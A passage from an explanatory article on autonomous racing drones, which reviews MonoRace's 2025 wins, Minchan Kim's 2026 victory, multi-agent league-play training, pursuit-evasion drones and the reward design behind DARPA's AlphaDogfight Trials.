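M16 set the fastest time, 16.56 seconds for two laps. The drone reached 28.23 m/s, or 102 km/h, though MAVLab had earlier announced 95.8 km/h. The team call this the fastest flight reported for a drone using only its own sensors and computer. The track was more than twice as long as the hall where Swift had reached about 22 m/s, so the drone had longer straights to gain speed. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the course as 170 metres long. If that is the length of one lap, M16 averaged about 74 km/h.

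### Flying with damaged images

The best evidence that the drone was robust came from a hardware fault. Long camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other electronics, and the interference covered parts of the image with coloured bars or shifted them out of place. Across ten recorded flights, the share of damaged images ranged from 8% to 75%. On one flight, the drone completed both laps even though half the images were damaged.

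GateNet usually found no gates in the damaged areas. The check on the corner pattern removed most of the remaining false corners, and the filter rejected any position too far from its prediction. An occasional good image was enough to correct the drift. Two of the ten flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, the fault damaged 75% of the images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passing through one gate before it hit the next.

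These safeguards worked against random damage from interference that nobody had designed to look like a gate. A convincing false gate close to the expected position might pass all three checks. The Delft team did not report testing this.

### How MonoRace beat three champions

The knockout tournament had three rounds. MonoRace met a former world champion of the Drone Champions League in each of them, and the organisers recorded these times:

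| Round | Network | MonoRace | Opponent | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | Vicent | none |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau | none |
| Final | M16 | none | Yuki | none |

None of the three pilots has a recorded finish against MonoRace. The results don't include a reason, but the pilots most likely crashed. The semi-final time of 16.59 seconds and the record of 16.56 appear to come from the same flight, since the team's timing differs slightly from the organisers'.

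Neither side has a recorded time for the final, and the published accounts don't make clear how MonoRace won it. Both drones may have crashed, with the judges giving the win to the one that had got further, as the rules of the Swift races provided. ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise in AI drone*, a release from the Abu Dhabi government's media office, says the drone won by "outpacing" a human pilot. Robin Ferede of the Delft team told ESA that the drone crossed the finish line first in "the final tournament", but he may have meant the tournament as a whole. Either statement would be hard to reconcile with a final in which neither side recorded a time.

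The human pilots did finish other heats. Rousseau took 24.07 seconds and Yuki 23.06 in quarter-finals where their autonomous opponents failed to finish, so neither pilot needed to take risks. Human pilots were quicker when they raced each other, finishing in 19.14 to 20.74 seconds, though the fastest was still about two and a half seconds slower than M16. These figures suggest that pilots adjust their speed to their opponent, and that MonoRace forced them to fly faster than they safely could.

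Three heats are much weaker evidence of who would usually win than Swift's 25 races. If two racers were equally good, a given one would win all three heats one time in eight. The times are more convincing, and they show that MonoRace could fly this track faster than these pilots. But MonoRace had no information about where the pilots' drones were, so the times don't show that it outmanoeuvred them.

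People made some of the tactical decisions for the drone. Ferede said the team adjusted the network between runs once they knew they would face the champions. They chose M16, a retrained version of M17 that was faster but riskier. The drone could not make this choice itself during a heat.

### Kim's win in January 2026

The second championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026 during a defence and unmanned systems exhibition in Abu Dhabi. Each drone again had one camera and an inertial measurement unit. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, gives the best lap in the autonomous speed event as 12.032 seconds, set by TII Racing, the team of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. MAVLab came second with 12.832 seconds. TII's drone then raced Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, in a best-of-nine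 final.

According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim began cautiously, often letting the drone take an early lead, flying clean lines behind it and waiting for it to crash. With the score at four wins each, he pushed harder from the start of the deciding heat, and the drone clipped a gate and could not continue. Accounts differ on who was leading at that moment. Khaleej Times describes Kim keeping his distance behind the drone, while the organisers' release says that he "maintained his lead".

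If Kim won mainly by waiting for the drone to crash, its crashes can't have been very rare, although the newspaper calls them "rare but costly". Suppose the drone won every heat it finished and crashed in one heat out of ten. Kim would win a best-of-nine final less than once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance, he would need the drone to crash in half of its heats. Either the drone crashed far more often than "rare" implies, or Kim was faster in some of the heats.

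A score of 5–4 is weak evidence of which side was better overall, but it does show, on a modest scale, that a pilot could beat a very fast drone by choosing how much risk to take. While the drone raced at its limit, Kim only had to stay close enough to benefit from a mistake, and he changed his approach when a single heat would decide the match.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said the main difference was that Kim had fallen during the contest and carried on, whereas her team's drone could not continue after a crash. After a crash, a human pilot can look at the video, work out which way is up and fly on. An autonomous drone has to estimate its position again, and the impact may have overloaded its accelerometer or moved its camera. MonoRace, like Swift, was not trained to recover from crashes, because its simulated flights ended when it hit a gate.

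Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera, and that the disturbance from a nearby drone can disrupt the sensors until the drone loses control. The air behind a racing drone is turbulent, and Kim complained about it too. He said that seeing the drone in front of him made him nervous and he had to calm himself down. Both sides therefore flew worse near other drones, but Kim could choose to keep his distance. Al Shehhi said her team trains its models with disturbances but still discovers some problems only after a real flight.

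Interference was even more visible when four autonomous drones raced each other. Khaleej Times reports that two of them hit gates almost at once and another spiralled off the course, leaving one to finish. The newspaper says it was probably the first race of its kind, although the 2025 championship had included one. ITWeb lists MAVLab as the winner of the main multi-drone race and credits the team with "strong multi-agent planning". If only one drone in four finished, though, a team could have won just by finishing.

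### The comparison with Go

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, called the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. The AlphaGo program's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol convinced many people that machines had overtaken humans at the game. MAVLab made a similar comparison and pointed out that the victories in chess and Go happened in virtual settings, while a drone has to win in the physical world.

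Go is also a warning, because programs that could beat any professional later turned out to have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97% of its games. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat KataGo failed to recognise until it was too late. The attacker was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

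Kim's win resembles the Go attack in that he beat a faster system by taking advantage of its failures. But the Go attack relied on unusual positions that ordinary opponents almost never produced, while Kim flew well and waited for crashes that also happened in ordinary racing. The drone's weakness was therefore easier to find, and its developers already knew about it.

A closer equivalent would be a pilot who deliberately caused the crashes, for example by flying just ahead of the drone to disturb the air or by blocking its view of a gate. The accounts of the Abu Dhabi races don't describe anyone trying this, and race rules would probably forbid some of it. An opponent outside a sporting event would have no such rules. The races therefore measure how well these drones perform against people trying to win, and the drones may perform quite differently against people trying to make them fail.

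The comparison with AlphaGo is also too generous because a human champion won the next edition of the same drone racing championship. After 2016, Go programs became so strong that human professionals had no realistic chance against them in normal play.

### A policy that works from images

MonoRace depends on a long chain of steps, most of which assume rectangular gates of a known size. Its policy also treats the estimated position as exact, even when the filter's estimate of its uncertainty is high. Several members of the same group have built a drone that replaces much of the chain with one learned system. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes this system as the first to go directly from pixels to motor commands.

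The pixels SkyDreamer receives are those of a black-and-white mask, not the original camera image. GateNet produces this mask from the camera image to show which pixels belong to a gate, and the policy receives it at a resolution of 64 × 64, together with the measured rotation and motor speeds. SkyDreamer also needs a description of where the gates are, partly because two places on a track can look identical but require different turns. It doesn't use the corner finder, the position calculation, the Kalman filter or the accelerometer.

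The system learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how its situation will change after each action. It keeps a compressed memory of what it has received so far, which matters because a single mask doesn't reveal the drone's speed. Training alternates between three steps:

1. The current policy flies in a simulator and stores the results.
2. The world model learns to predict these results.
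3. The policy practises inside the world model, without the simulator, in imagined flights of 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds.

The third step saves a great deal of computing, because the simulator doesn't have to draw an image for every practice step.

During training, the world model also learned to estimate values available only in the simulator, such as the drone's true position, its camera angle and the strength of its motors. In flight, the model infers these values, and engineers can read out its estimates to see, for example, where on the track it places the drone. Most earlier image-based policies gave no such information, so an engineer could see that a drone had crashed but not whether the cause was a wrong position estimate or a bad manoeuvre.

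The inferred values are useful in flight as well. SkyDreamer estimates the camera angle, so the team doesn't have to recalibrate the camera after every crash. As the battery runs down, the system detects that the motors can no longer reach their full speed and adjusts its path. The policy also learned to point the camera towards the gates, although the reward had no term for this.

SkyDreamer reached 21 m/s and 6 g on a real drone, with all the computing on board. Verraest and colleagues rate it as "likely" at champion level, mainly because these figures are close to those of Swift and MonoRace. But flying fast in tests is not the same as beating a champion. SkyDreamer's speed was also well below MonoRace's top speed, and the team flew two of the three test tracks in a space only 8 metres square.

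### TII's earlier races against Kim

*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of tests in which Kim flew against an earlier version of TII's drone, before the 2026 final. That drone had a stereo camera, so the results don't apply directly to the single-camera drone of January 2026.

The system used gate positions to correct the camera module's odometry, much as Swift did. It flew with conventional control, following a path the team had calculated in advance. To keep thrust in reserve, the team planned for a maximum thrust of only 3.8 times the drone's weight, although the motors could produce about 7 times.

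They tested the drone in an arena with motion capture, then in a hangar without it, where they had rebuilt Swift's course. The pilots flew drones with the same weight and motors. The table shows the results for Kim and the drone when it relied only on its own sensors.

| Place | Racer | Average lap | Best lap | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Kim | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 196 | 5 |
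| Arena | TII drone | 4.65 s | 4.40 s | 6 | 0 |
| Hangar | Kim | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 63 | 2 |
| Hangar | TII drone | 6.02 s | 5.92 s | 45 | 4 |

In the arena, the drone was slightly faster than Kim on average, though over only six laps, and Kim's best lap was more than half a second faster than the drone's. In the hangar, Kim was faster on both measures. The drone was much more consistent: its lap times typically varied by 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 for Kim. Two other professional pilots were far slower than both in the arena, so whether the drone had reached "human level" depended heavily on which pilot it was compared with.

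To prepare the drone for a new place, the team only had to correct the labels on 80 new images to retrain the gate detector, adjust the camera's exposure and calculate a new path. With these changes, the drone also raced at two public demonstrations in 2024, one of them outdoors at the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, and beat one of the slower professional pilots.

The drone had more trouble with other aircraft than with new surroundings. Three of its four crashes in the hangar were collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them. Bosello and colleagues describe the drone as consistent "even to a fault". They list races between humans and robots on a shared track as one of the problems to solve before such machines can safely operate alongside people.

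## Drones that learn to race against opponents

Swift and MonoRace had no information about other aircraft, and when four autonomous drones raced each other in Abu Dhabi in 2026, only one finished. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that receives its rivals' positions and velocities and learned to race by flying against opponents in simulation. The Zurich group that built Swift developed it with Google DeepMind. The policy beat a Swiss champion in real races and sometimes overtook other drones, which brings it closer to outmanoeuvring opponents than any system described so far.

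Geles and colleagues argue that a race between two aircraft is too easy a test. Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed against a human, so it seldom had to deal with its opponent after the start. With four aircraft on the track, several may reach a gate together, and each disturbs the air for the others. The researchers compare this with poker, where programs beat the best humans at the two-player game before they could win at the six-player game. In the two-player game, a program can calculate a strategy that won't lose on average whatever the opponent does, but there is no such guarantee with six players.

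### The race as a game

In ordinary reinforcement learning the simulator follows fixed rules, so the best policy stays the same throughout training. Geles and colleagues treat the race as a *Markov game*, in which several learners share one world and each one's result depends on what all of them do. The best line through a gate now depends on whether a rival is about to take it. Each drone still tries to maximise its own total reward:

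expected value of Σ γᵗ × *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, set at 0.985, makes later rewards count for less. The policy issues 50 commands a second, so a reward one second ahead counts for 47% of an immediate one. A reward five seconds ahead, about a lap later, counts for 2%. Any tactics the policy learned must therefore increase its reward within a few seconds.

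The reward at each step has four parts:

*r* = *r*(progress) − *r*(rotation) − *r*(proximity) + *r*(rank)

- *r*(progress) is the distance gained towards the next gate, at one point per metre.
- *r*(rotation) is a small penalty for fast rotation.
- *r*(proximity) is a penalty for flying within 20 centimetres of a rival.
- *r*(rank) is 0.01 points for the leader and less for each place behind, down to 0.0025 for the last of four.

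At 15 m/s, roughly the average speed over a lap, a drone covers 30 centimetres per step and earns 0.3 points for progress. Being first instead of last adds 0.0075 points, as much as flying another 7.5 millimetres. Geles and colleagues therefore rewarded the policy almost entirely for getting round the track quickly rather than for beating opponents.

### Handling any number of rivals

A neural network normally needs a fixed number of inputs, but the number of rivals varies and drops as drones crash. A simple solution is to reserve input slots for ten rivals and fill the empty ones with zeros. The network then has to learn separately that a rival in the third slot matters as much as one in the first.

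Geles and colleagues used *attention* instead. The network turns the six numbers that describe each rival (its relative position and velocity) into a key and a value, which are both short lists of numbers. It compares each key with a query, another list of numbers that it learned during training. The better the match, the greater the weight *w* of that rival's value in a sum:

summary = *w*₁ × value₁ + *w*₂ × value₂ + …

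The weights add up to 1, so the summary has the same size whether there is one rival or seven, and the order in which the rivals are listed doesn't change it. Training determines what each of the network's four queries responds to. For example, one might give most weight to the nearest rival, and another to a rival that is closing in fast.

The policy combines this summary with 39 numbers describing the drone and the next two gates. Unlike Swift's policy, it also has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. When the researchers replaced attention with ten places reserved for information about opponents, the drone crashed into gates more often than into rivals, because the badly organised information disturbed even its basic flying.

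### Modelling the air from other drones

A drone stays up by pushing air down, and this downwash disturbs any aircraft that flies through it. The simulator represents it with particles. At every step it releases 96 of them beneath each rotor, with an initial speed of

*v* = √( *T* / (2 × ρ × *A*) )

where *T* is the thrust, ρ the density of air and *A* the area the propeller sweeps. For the 220-gram drones in these races, the formula gives about 7 m/s in a hover and 18 m/s at full thrust. The particles spread out and slow down, and the simulator adds the resulting wind to the drag on any drone they reach. Geles and colleagues call the airflow model "only a very coarse approximation".

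The researchers tested the value of training with downwash by flying two drones in circles, one half a metre above the other. When the lower drone had been trained with downwash, it sped up until it was ahead of the upper one and held a steady height. When it had been trained without downwash, it tended to stay near or behind the upper drone, and its height varied more. The upper drone received no information about the lower one, so the difference came from the lower drone's policy alone.

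### League play

A policy that trains only against its own latest version may forget how to race against earlier styles as it learns to beat a new one. Training against fixed opponents avoids this problem, but the policy can learn to exploit their particular weaknesses instead of learning to race.

Geles and colleagues used *league play*, which DeepMind had earlier used for the computer game StarCraft II. One policy learns at a time, while its opponents stay fixed during the race. With a probability of 75%, the opponents are past versions of the learning policy, a method called fictitious self-play. The training program saves a version every 100 rounds and chooses version *k* with a probability proportional to *k*^0.9. By the end of training there are about 55 versions, and the newest is 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest.

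The remaining opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four trained alone, so they fly very fast and ignore other drones. The other 16 are versions of four policies that trained together in the same races. The pool provides reckless and unusual opponents that self-play alone would rarely produce.

Early in training, the rivals were invisible and the drone could fly through them, so the policy could learn to fly before it had to race. The gates started at twice their real size and gradually shrank. Once the fixed pool was ready, training took about 27 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered 200 million steps, equivalent to 46 days of flight.

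### Nine races against Marvin Schaepper

The real races took place on the same split S course that Swift had flown. Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion, flew the same model of drone and practiced for two hours beforehand. The table gives the best times and the average completion, which is the share of the three laps an aircraft flew before crashing.

| Race | Racer | Flights | Completion | Best first lap | Best three laps |
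|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trial | Drone | 13 | 100% | 5.54 s | 16.07 s |
| Time trial | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 6.63 s | 17.11 s |
| Four drones | Drones | 12 | 91% | 6.08 s | 16.81 s |
| One drone, one human | Drone | 5 | 100% | 5.76 s | 16.28 s |
| One drone, one human | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 6.06 s | 17.09 s |
| Three drones, one human | Drones | 12 | 92% | 6.00 s | 16.64 s |
| Three drones, one human | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 6.55 s | 25.78 s |

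Schaepper finished ahead of a drone in only one of the nine races, when two drones collided and he came second. He never crashed in the time trials, but in the one-to-one races he completed little more than half the distance on average. His best first lap in those races was more than half a second faster than in the time trials, so he was probably taking more risks. Schaepper said that falling behind at the start forces a pilot onto riskier lines. He also found it hard to plan an overtake when several drones were flying close together.

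According to Geles and colleagues, the drones kept the same safety margins whether they were leading or trailing. The reward may explain this, since a drone in last place lost too little to make a risky overtake worthwhile. The drones were usually ahead of Schaepper, though, so these races provide little evidence of how they behave when trailing a human.

The evidence that the drones were safer around a human is also thin. In one of the nine races, Schaepper's drone and an autonomous one touched in mid-air. Swift lost four of its 25 races after such a collision. With so few races, one in nine is not clearly better than four in 25. Geles and colleagues raced only the league-trained policy against Schaepper, so they did not directly compare it with a policy that ignores rivals.

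### Whether the drones were superhuman

The five one-to-one races support the word "superhuman" in the paper's title to some extent. If the drone and Schaepper had been equally good, the drone would have had only a 3% chance of winning all five. But Schaepper was the only human pilot, and other champions might have been faster, or might have changed their tactics as Minchan Kim did in Abu Dhabi.

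The drone also gained nearly all its advantage at the start. In the time trials, its best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than Schaepper's, and its best three-lap time 1.04 seconds faster. The drone started from a hover, while Schaepper chose to start from a podium to avoid holding his position during the countdown. Geles and colleagues delayed the drone's start by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times, so quicker reactions don't explain the gap.

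When both passed the first gate already at speed, Schaepper's best lap took 5.19 seconds and the drone's took 5.10. The researchers argue from these similar times that the difference in the races came from competition and not from piloting skill. But the races began from a standstill at the start line, where the drone had its largest advantage, so Schaepper had to make up ground from the first lap.

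The drones also had much better information than Schaepper, who had only the view from his drone's camera. A system of 42 cameras tracked every aircraft up to 400 times a second, and the policy received the position and velocity of each rival, including those behind. The researchers added noise to this data in training and sometimes hid rivals from the policy, but they list racing with onboard cameras as future work.

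Guido de Croon of the Delft team told Live Science that MonoRace, which raced with a single camera, trained in a simulator that drew no images. This was possible because its policy receives an estimate of the drone's state. League play could also do without simulated images if a drone could estimate its rivals' positions from its own camera. That is harder than finding fixed gates on a map, because rivals move and are often out of view. Until a drone can do this, "superhuman" is too strong a word for racing in a group, although the drone that raced Schaepper was certainly faster at the start.

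### 64,000 simulated races

Geles and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in simulation. They took four policies from each of five training methods, drew 1,000 line-ups of four from these 20 policies, and raced each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions.

Policies trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most of their races. Policies trained together averaged 5.02 seconds and performed poorly against unfamiliar opponents. Fictitious self-play raised the completion rate to about 80%, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. League play had the highest completion rate and an average lap of 4.96 seconds, 0.03 seconds slower than training alone. League play had some advantage in this test because its training pool contained policies of the same kinds as two of its rival groups.

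The policies that ignored their rivals still took the most first places, and Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these policies may be the better choice when only winning matters. The league-trained policies finished more often and rarely came last. Taking account of opponents therefore helped less with beating them than the completion figures suggest.

In a separate test, each policy raced against copies of itself, with one to eight drones per race. On average across these races, 23% of the league-trained drones crashed, compared with 78% of those trained alone. The test was especially hard for policies trained alone, because identical copies fly the same line. When four of them raced, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

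The policies that had trained together almost never hit each other, because each had settled on a different line. This arrangement worked only with those partners, and when one of the policies raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. League-trained drones completed about 90% of the distance in races of four, the number they had trained with, but only 56% in races of eight.

### What the value maps show

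Geles and colleagues examined the policy's *critic* to find out whether the policy anticipates its rivals. The critic is a second network, used only in training, that estimates how much reward the drone can expect from its current situation. The researchers took four moments from a real overtake at the split S and varied only the drone's position in the critic's input. Colouring each position by the critic's estimate gives a map of good and bad places to be.

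The critic's value estimates are low around each rival and also ahead of it, along the path it is about to fly. If the critic responded only to distance, the low-value area would extend equally far on every side. The maps therefore support the claim that the system learned to avoid places where a rival will soon be.

Maps of the critic's estimates don't show that it learned what rivals intend to do. The critic receives each rival's velocity, so it could produce the same estimates by projecting each rival forward in its current direction. Geles and colleagues suggest that the system has implicitly learned a model of how drones interact, but a rival that brakes or turns unexpectedly would be a better test. The maps show which situations the critic learned to associate with reward, but the policy flies the drone and may not respond to all of them.

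The researchers list blocking, yielding and overtaking among the behaviours that emerged. They saw several overtakes in the real races but say these were infrequent because all the drones flew close to the fastest possible line. An overtake that depends on where a rival is heading counts as outmanoeuvring by the definition used here. But most of the victories over Schaepper came from a fast start and his crashes, so the drones mainly outflew him rather than outmanoeuvring him.

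### Where the safety came from

Geles and colleagues write that their policies learned safe behaviour "through self-play, without explicit safety constraints". This is true in the sense that no rule forbids the drone to enter any part of the air. But the reward contains an explicit penalty for flying close to a rival:

*r*(proximity) = (0.01 × speed + 1) × exp(−7 × *g*)

Here *g* is the distance to the nearest rival minus the collision distance of 10 centimetres, all divided by 10 centimetres. At 15 m/s the penalty is 1.15 points at contact, 0.035 at 15 centimetres and 0.001 at 20. Since a drone earns about 0.3 points per step for progress, the penalty matters only in the last few centimetres before a collision.

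The penalty for hitting a rival is only a little over one point, but the drone has a stronger reason to avoid collisions, because most of them end its race. At 0.3 points per step, the discounted value of the rest of the flight is about 0.3 / (1 − 0.985), or 20 points. The designers wrote both the penalty and the rule that a crash ends the flight, and most of the incentive for safety comes from that rule.

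The policy learned how to avoid rivals through self-play, but the researchers chose how much weight to give avoidance. The factor of 0.01 in the proximity term also appears in the collision penalty, and raising it produced slower but safer policies. The researchers chose a value at which the drones completed over 89% of the distance in four-drone races.

The policy represents each rival only as a position and a velocity, and the reward has no term for damage to the other aircraft. Training would therefore give a larger drone that could survive a collision much less incentive to avoid one, which matters for flying near people. A penalty in the reward also cannot guarantee a minimum distance, as a separate safety system might.

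### A reward for being ahead

A policy gains more from interfering with its rival if the reward depends heavily on who is in front. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, used this kind of reward to train two drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing the lap first. Each lap had six gate passes, so a drone earned 110 points for leading throughout and 30 for trailing throughout.

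The researchers describe this as a reward for winning, although it also gave points for every gate passed and subtracted points for crashes and fast rotation. It left out the usual reward for getting closer to the next gate, but the drones still learned to fly fast because a slow drone seldom led. In simulation, the policy raced one trained alone with the usual reward 50 times on each of two tracks without obstacles. It won 100% of the races on one track and 84% on the other.

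The difference was greatest on tracks where obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The usual reward penalises such a detour, and the policy trained alone with it never completed a lap on these tracks, while the policy trained by competing did. The competitive policy also transferred better to real drones. Their average speed differed from the simulator's prediction by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the policy trained alone.

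The drone also flew differently depending on whether its opponent was still racing, which Swift could not do. It reached 9.9 m/s against an active opponent, but only 8.7 m/s once the opponent had crashed, and it took the last gate at 5.4 m/s instead of 8.3. First place was then certain, so there was no reason to risk a crash.

In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as blocking that the drone had learned, and it is a clearer case of outmanoeuvring than anything in the races against Schaepper. The reward penalised a drone only for its own crashes, so pushing a rival into a gate brought no penalty and secured the lead. One example doesn't show how often the drones did this, or whether they would do it to a human pilot.

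The policy had more trouble with a bad opponent than with good ones. In three real races against a policy that flew erratically, it crashed every time, twice when it was clearly ahead. No opponent in its training had flown like that. Inexperienced human pilots might be equally unlike its training opponents, so its results against champions may not predict how it would race against novices.

### Chasing and evading

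A drone can win a race by flying a fast lap and ignoring its opponents, but a drone in a chase must respond to where its target goes. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues trained pursuers and evaders at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and flew both on real 40-gram drones, using motion capture. Other work has flown only one side. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a real pursuer chased a simulated evader.

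The pursuer scored a capture when it came within 10 centimetres of the evader in simulation, or 15 on the real drones, which have propeller guards. The evader earned reward for every moment it stayed free. As in league play, both trained against a growing collection of past opponents, over 13 generations. The program chose 70% of opponents with equal probability and the other 30% in proportion to the square of the learner's failure rate against them. Within that 30%, an opponent that won 80% of the time had 16 times the weight of one that won 20%. In simulation, this method produced better all-round policies than training against only the latest opponent.

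The team flew 42 trials with real drones. The main pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 trials, and the main evader escaped other pursuers in 8 of 11. In six trials a person steered one of the drones, three times as the evader and three times as the pursuer, and lost to the learned policy every time. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues say these six trials were not a fair contest of agility, because the person could only command a velocity while the policies controlled thrust and rotation directly.

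The researchers also tested whether the pursuer anticipates the evader's movement. In five flights, the pursuer headed more towards where the evader would be in 0.3 seconds if it kept its current velocity than towards where it was. In simulation, the pursuer was slower and made fewer captures when the evader's velocity was hidden from it. So the pursuer aims ahead of its target, but the researchers decline to call this explicit prediction. The drones' policies have no memory, so they can't learn an opponent's habits during a flight.

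Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more elaborate manoeuvre in *AgilePE*. Their pursuer has to keep the evader inside a cone in front of it. In simulation, one evader learned to exploit the time that a pursuer following a simple rule needed to turn round. It dashed behind the pursuer, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled to stay out of view. An evader made a similar move in real flights with motion capture, but the team presents these as examples and gives no success rate.

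The main limitation of most of this work, as of the races against Schaepper, is that the drones get their opponents' positions from an external source. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) partly addresses this by training drones on images from a simulated onboard camera. The images are only 64 × 64 pixels and the opponent is already marked in them, so the policy doesn't have to pick out the opponent against a real background.

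### The researchers' warning about misuse

Geles and colleagues warn that tight formation flight, strategic manoeuvring and resistance to disturbances could be used in ways they did not intend. They describe their research as civilian and sporting, and discourage any use that could harm people. They also see an accountability problem, because nobody wrote down the rules a learned policy uses to assess collision risk. They propose value maps as one way for investigators to inspect that assessment.

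Such a warning does not stop anyone from repeating the training, which takes only a single consumer graphics card. The need for motion capture is a more serious obstacle for now, but the researchers want to remove it for civilian reasons.

Other groups already have security uses in mind. The KTH team says it aims to intercept intruding drones, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work of Pasumarti and colleagues. The KTH pursuer approaches gently because its reward for a capture shrinks when it closes in faster than 1.5 m/s, falling to 5% of the full amount at 2.5 m/s. The gentle approach depends on this single term in the reward, which another developer could leave out.

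Tang and colleagues argue that adversarial drones have to operate without a human in the loop, because radio links are slow, opponents can jam them, and fast engagements overload the operator. These are good reasons to let software fly the aircraft, but much weaker reasons to let it choose the target, since a person can often do that before the chase begins.

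## From a simulated dogfight to a real fighter jet

In August 2020, two years before Swift's races, software from a small AI company called Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five simulated F-16 dogfights in the finale of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. In 2023, learned agents (programs that choose the aircraft's actions from moment to moment) flew a real, modified F-16 against a crewed one over California. The US military has kept the score of those fights secret. In 2025, another agent flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter.

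### The rules of the simulated fight

In a dogfight, two aircraft fight close enough to see each other. Each pilot usually tries to get behind the other, where the opponent's gun can't reach. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the competition. The eight teams, including one from Lockheed Martin, had less than a year to prepare. APL gave them practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest flew straight ahead. A scripted one chose a prepared response to the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer overshot. The hardest had learned by flying against earlier versions of itself.

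Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. The damage per second depended on the distance *d* in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

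An opponent 500 feet away lost one point of health per second, and one 1,750 feet away lost half a point. The simulator fired no shells, so pointing the nose accurately was enough. That was still difficult, because the cone was only about 32 metres across even at its far end. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

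### How the runner-up learned to fight

Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Pope and colleagues built the Lockheed agent and describe its training in detail. Heron may have trained its agent differently, but both teams faced the same scoring rules.

An untrained agent gets almost no feedback from those rules, since an aircraft flying at random rarely holds an opponent inside a 2-degree cone. The Lockheed team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, which it designed with advice from fighter pilots. Most of these rewards depend on two angles. The track angle θ is measured between the agent's nose and the opponent, so it is zero when the agent points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle φ is measured between the opponent's tail and the agent, so it is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent.

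The team trained three separate policies with different rewards. The *control zone* policy learned to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not easily escape. The main term in its reward is roughly

- 1 − θ/180 when the agent is behind the opponent
- −1 when the agent is in front of it.

The other two policies were shooters. Their reward replaced this term with −(θ/180)^(4/9), which ignores φ. The penalty is 0.28 when the aim is off by 10 degrees and still 0.10 when it is off by 1 degree, so the policy gains from correcting even small errors. All three policies also earned points for having the opponent in their sights and lost points for being in the opponent's. The aggressive shooter earned most from close shots, which do the most damage, while the conservative shooter earned the same for shots at any distance.

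A fourth network, the policy selector, chose one of the three policies ten times a second. The chosen policy then moved the simulated stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The team trained all four networks with an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which maximises

expected value of Σ ( *r*ₜ + α × *H*ₜ )

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *H*ₜ, the entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its choices among possible actions. The bonus for entropy, weighted by α, encourages the policy to keep trying alternatives before it settles on one way of fighting.

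Each of the three policies took up to a month to train, and the selector up to a week, on a cloud computer with eight graphics processors. Swift's policy had needed 50 minutes. The agent practised against itself and 30 other opponents, and fought more often against those that were hard to beat. In a test of 100 fights against the first version of the agent, the version the team entered won 64, lost 15 and drew 21.

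The team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because they rounded numbers differently. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up until the aircraft was in a different position. The team solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places. For anyone certifying such software, this means a test on one computer may not predict the result on another.

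### Why the agents attacked head-on

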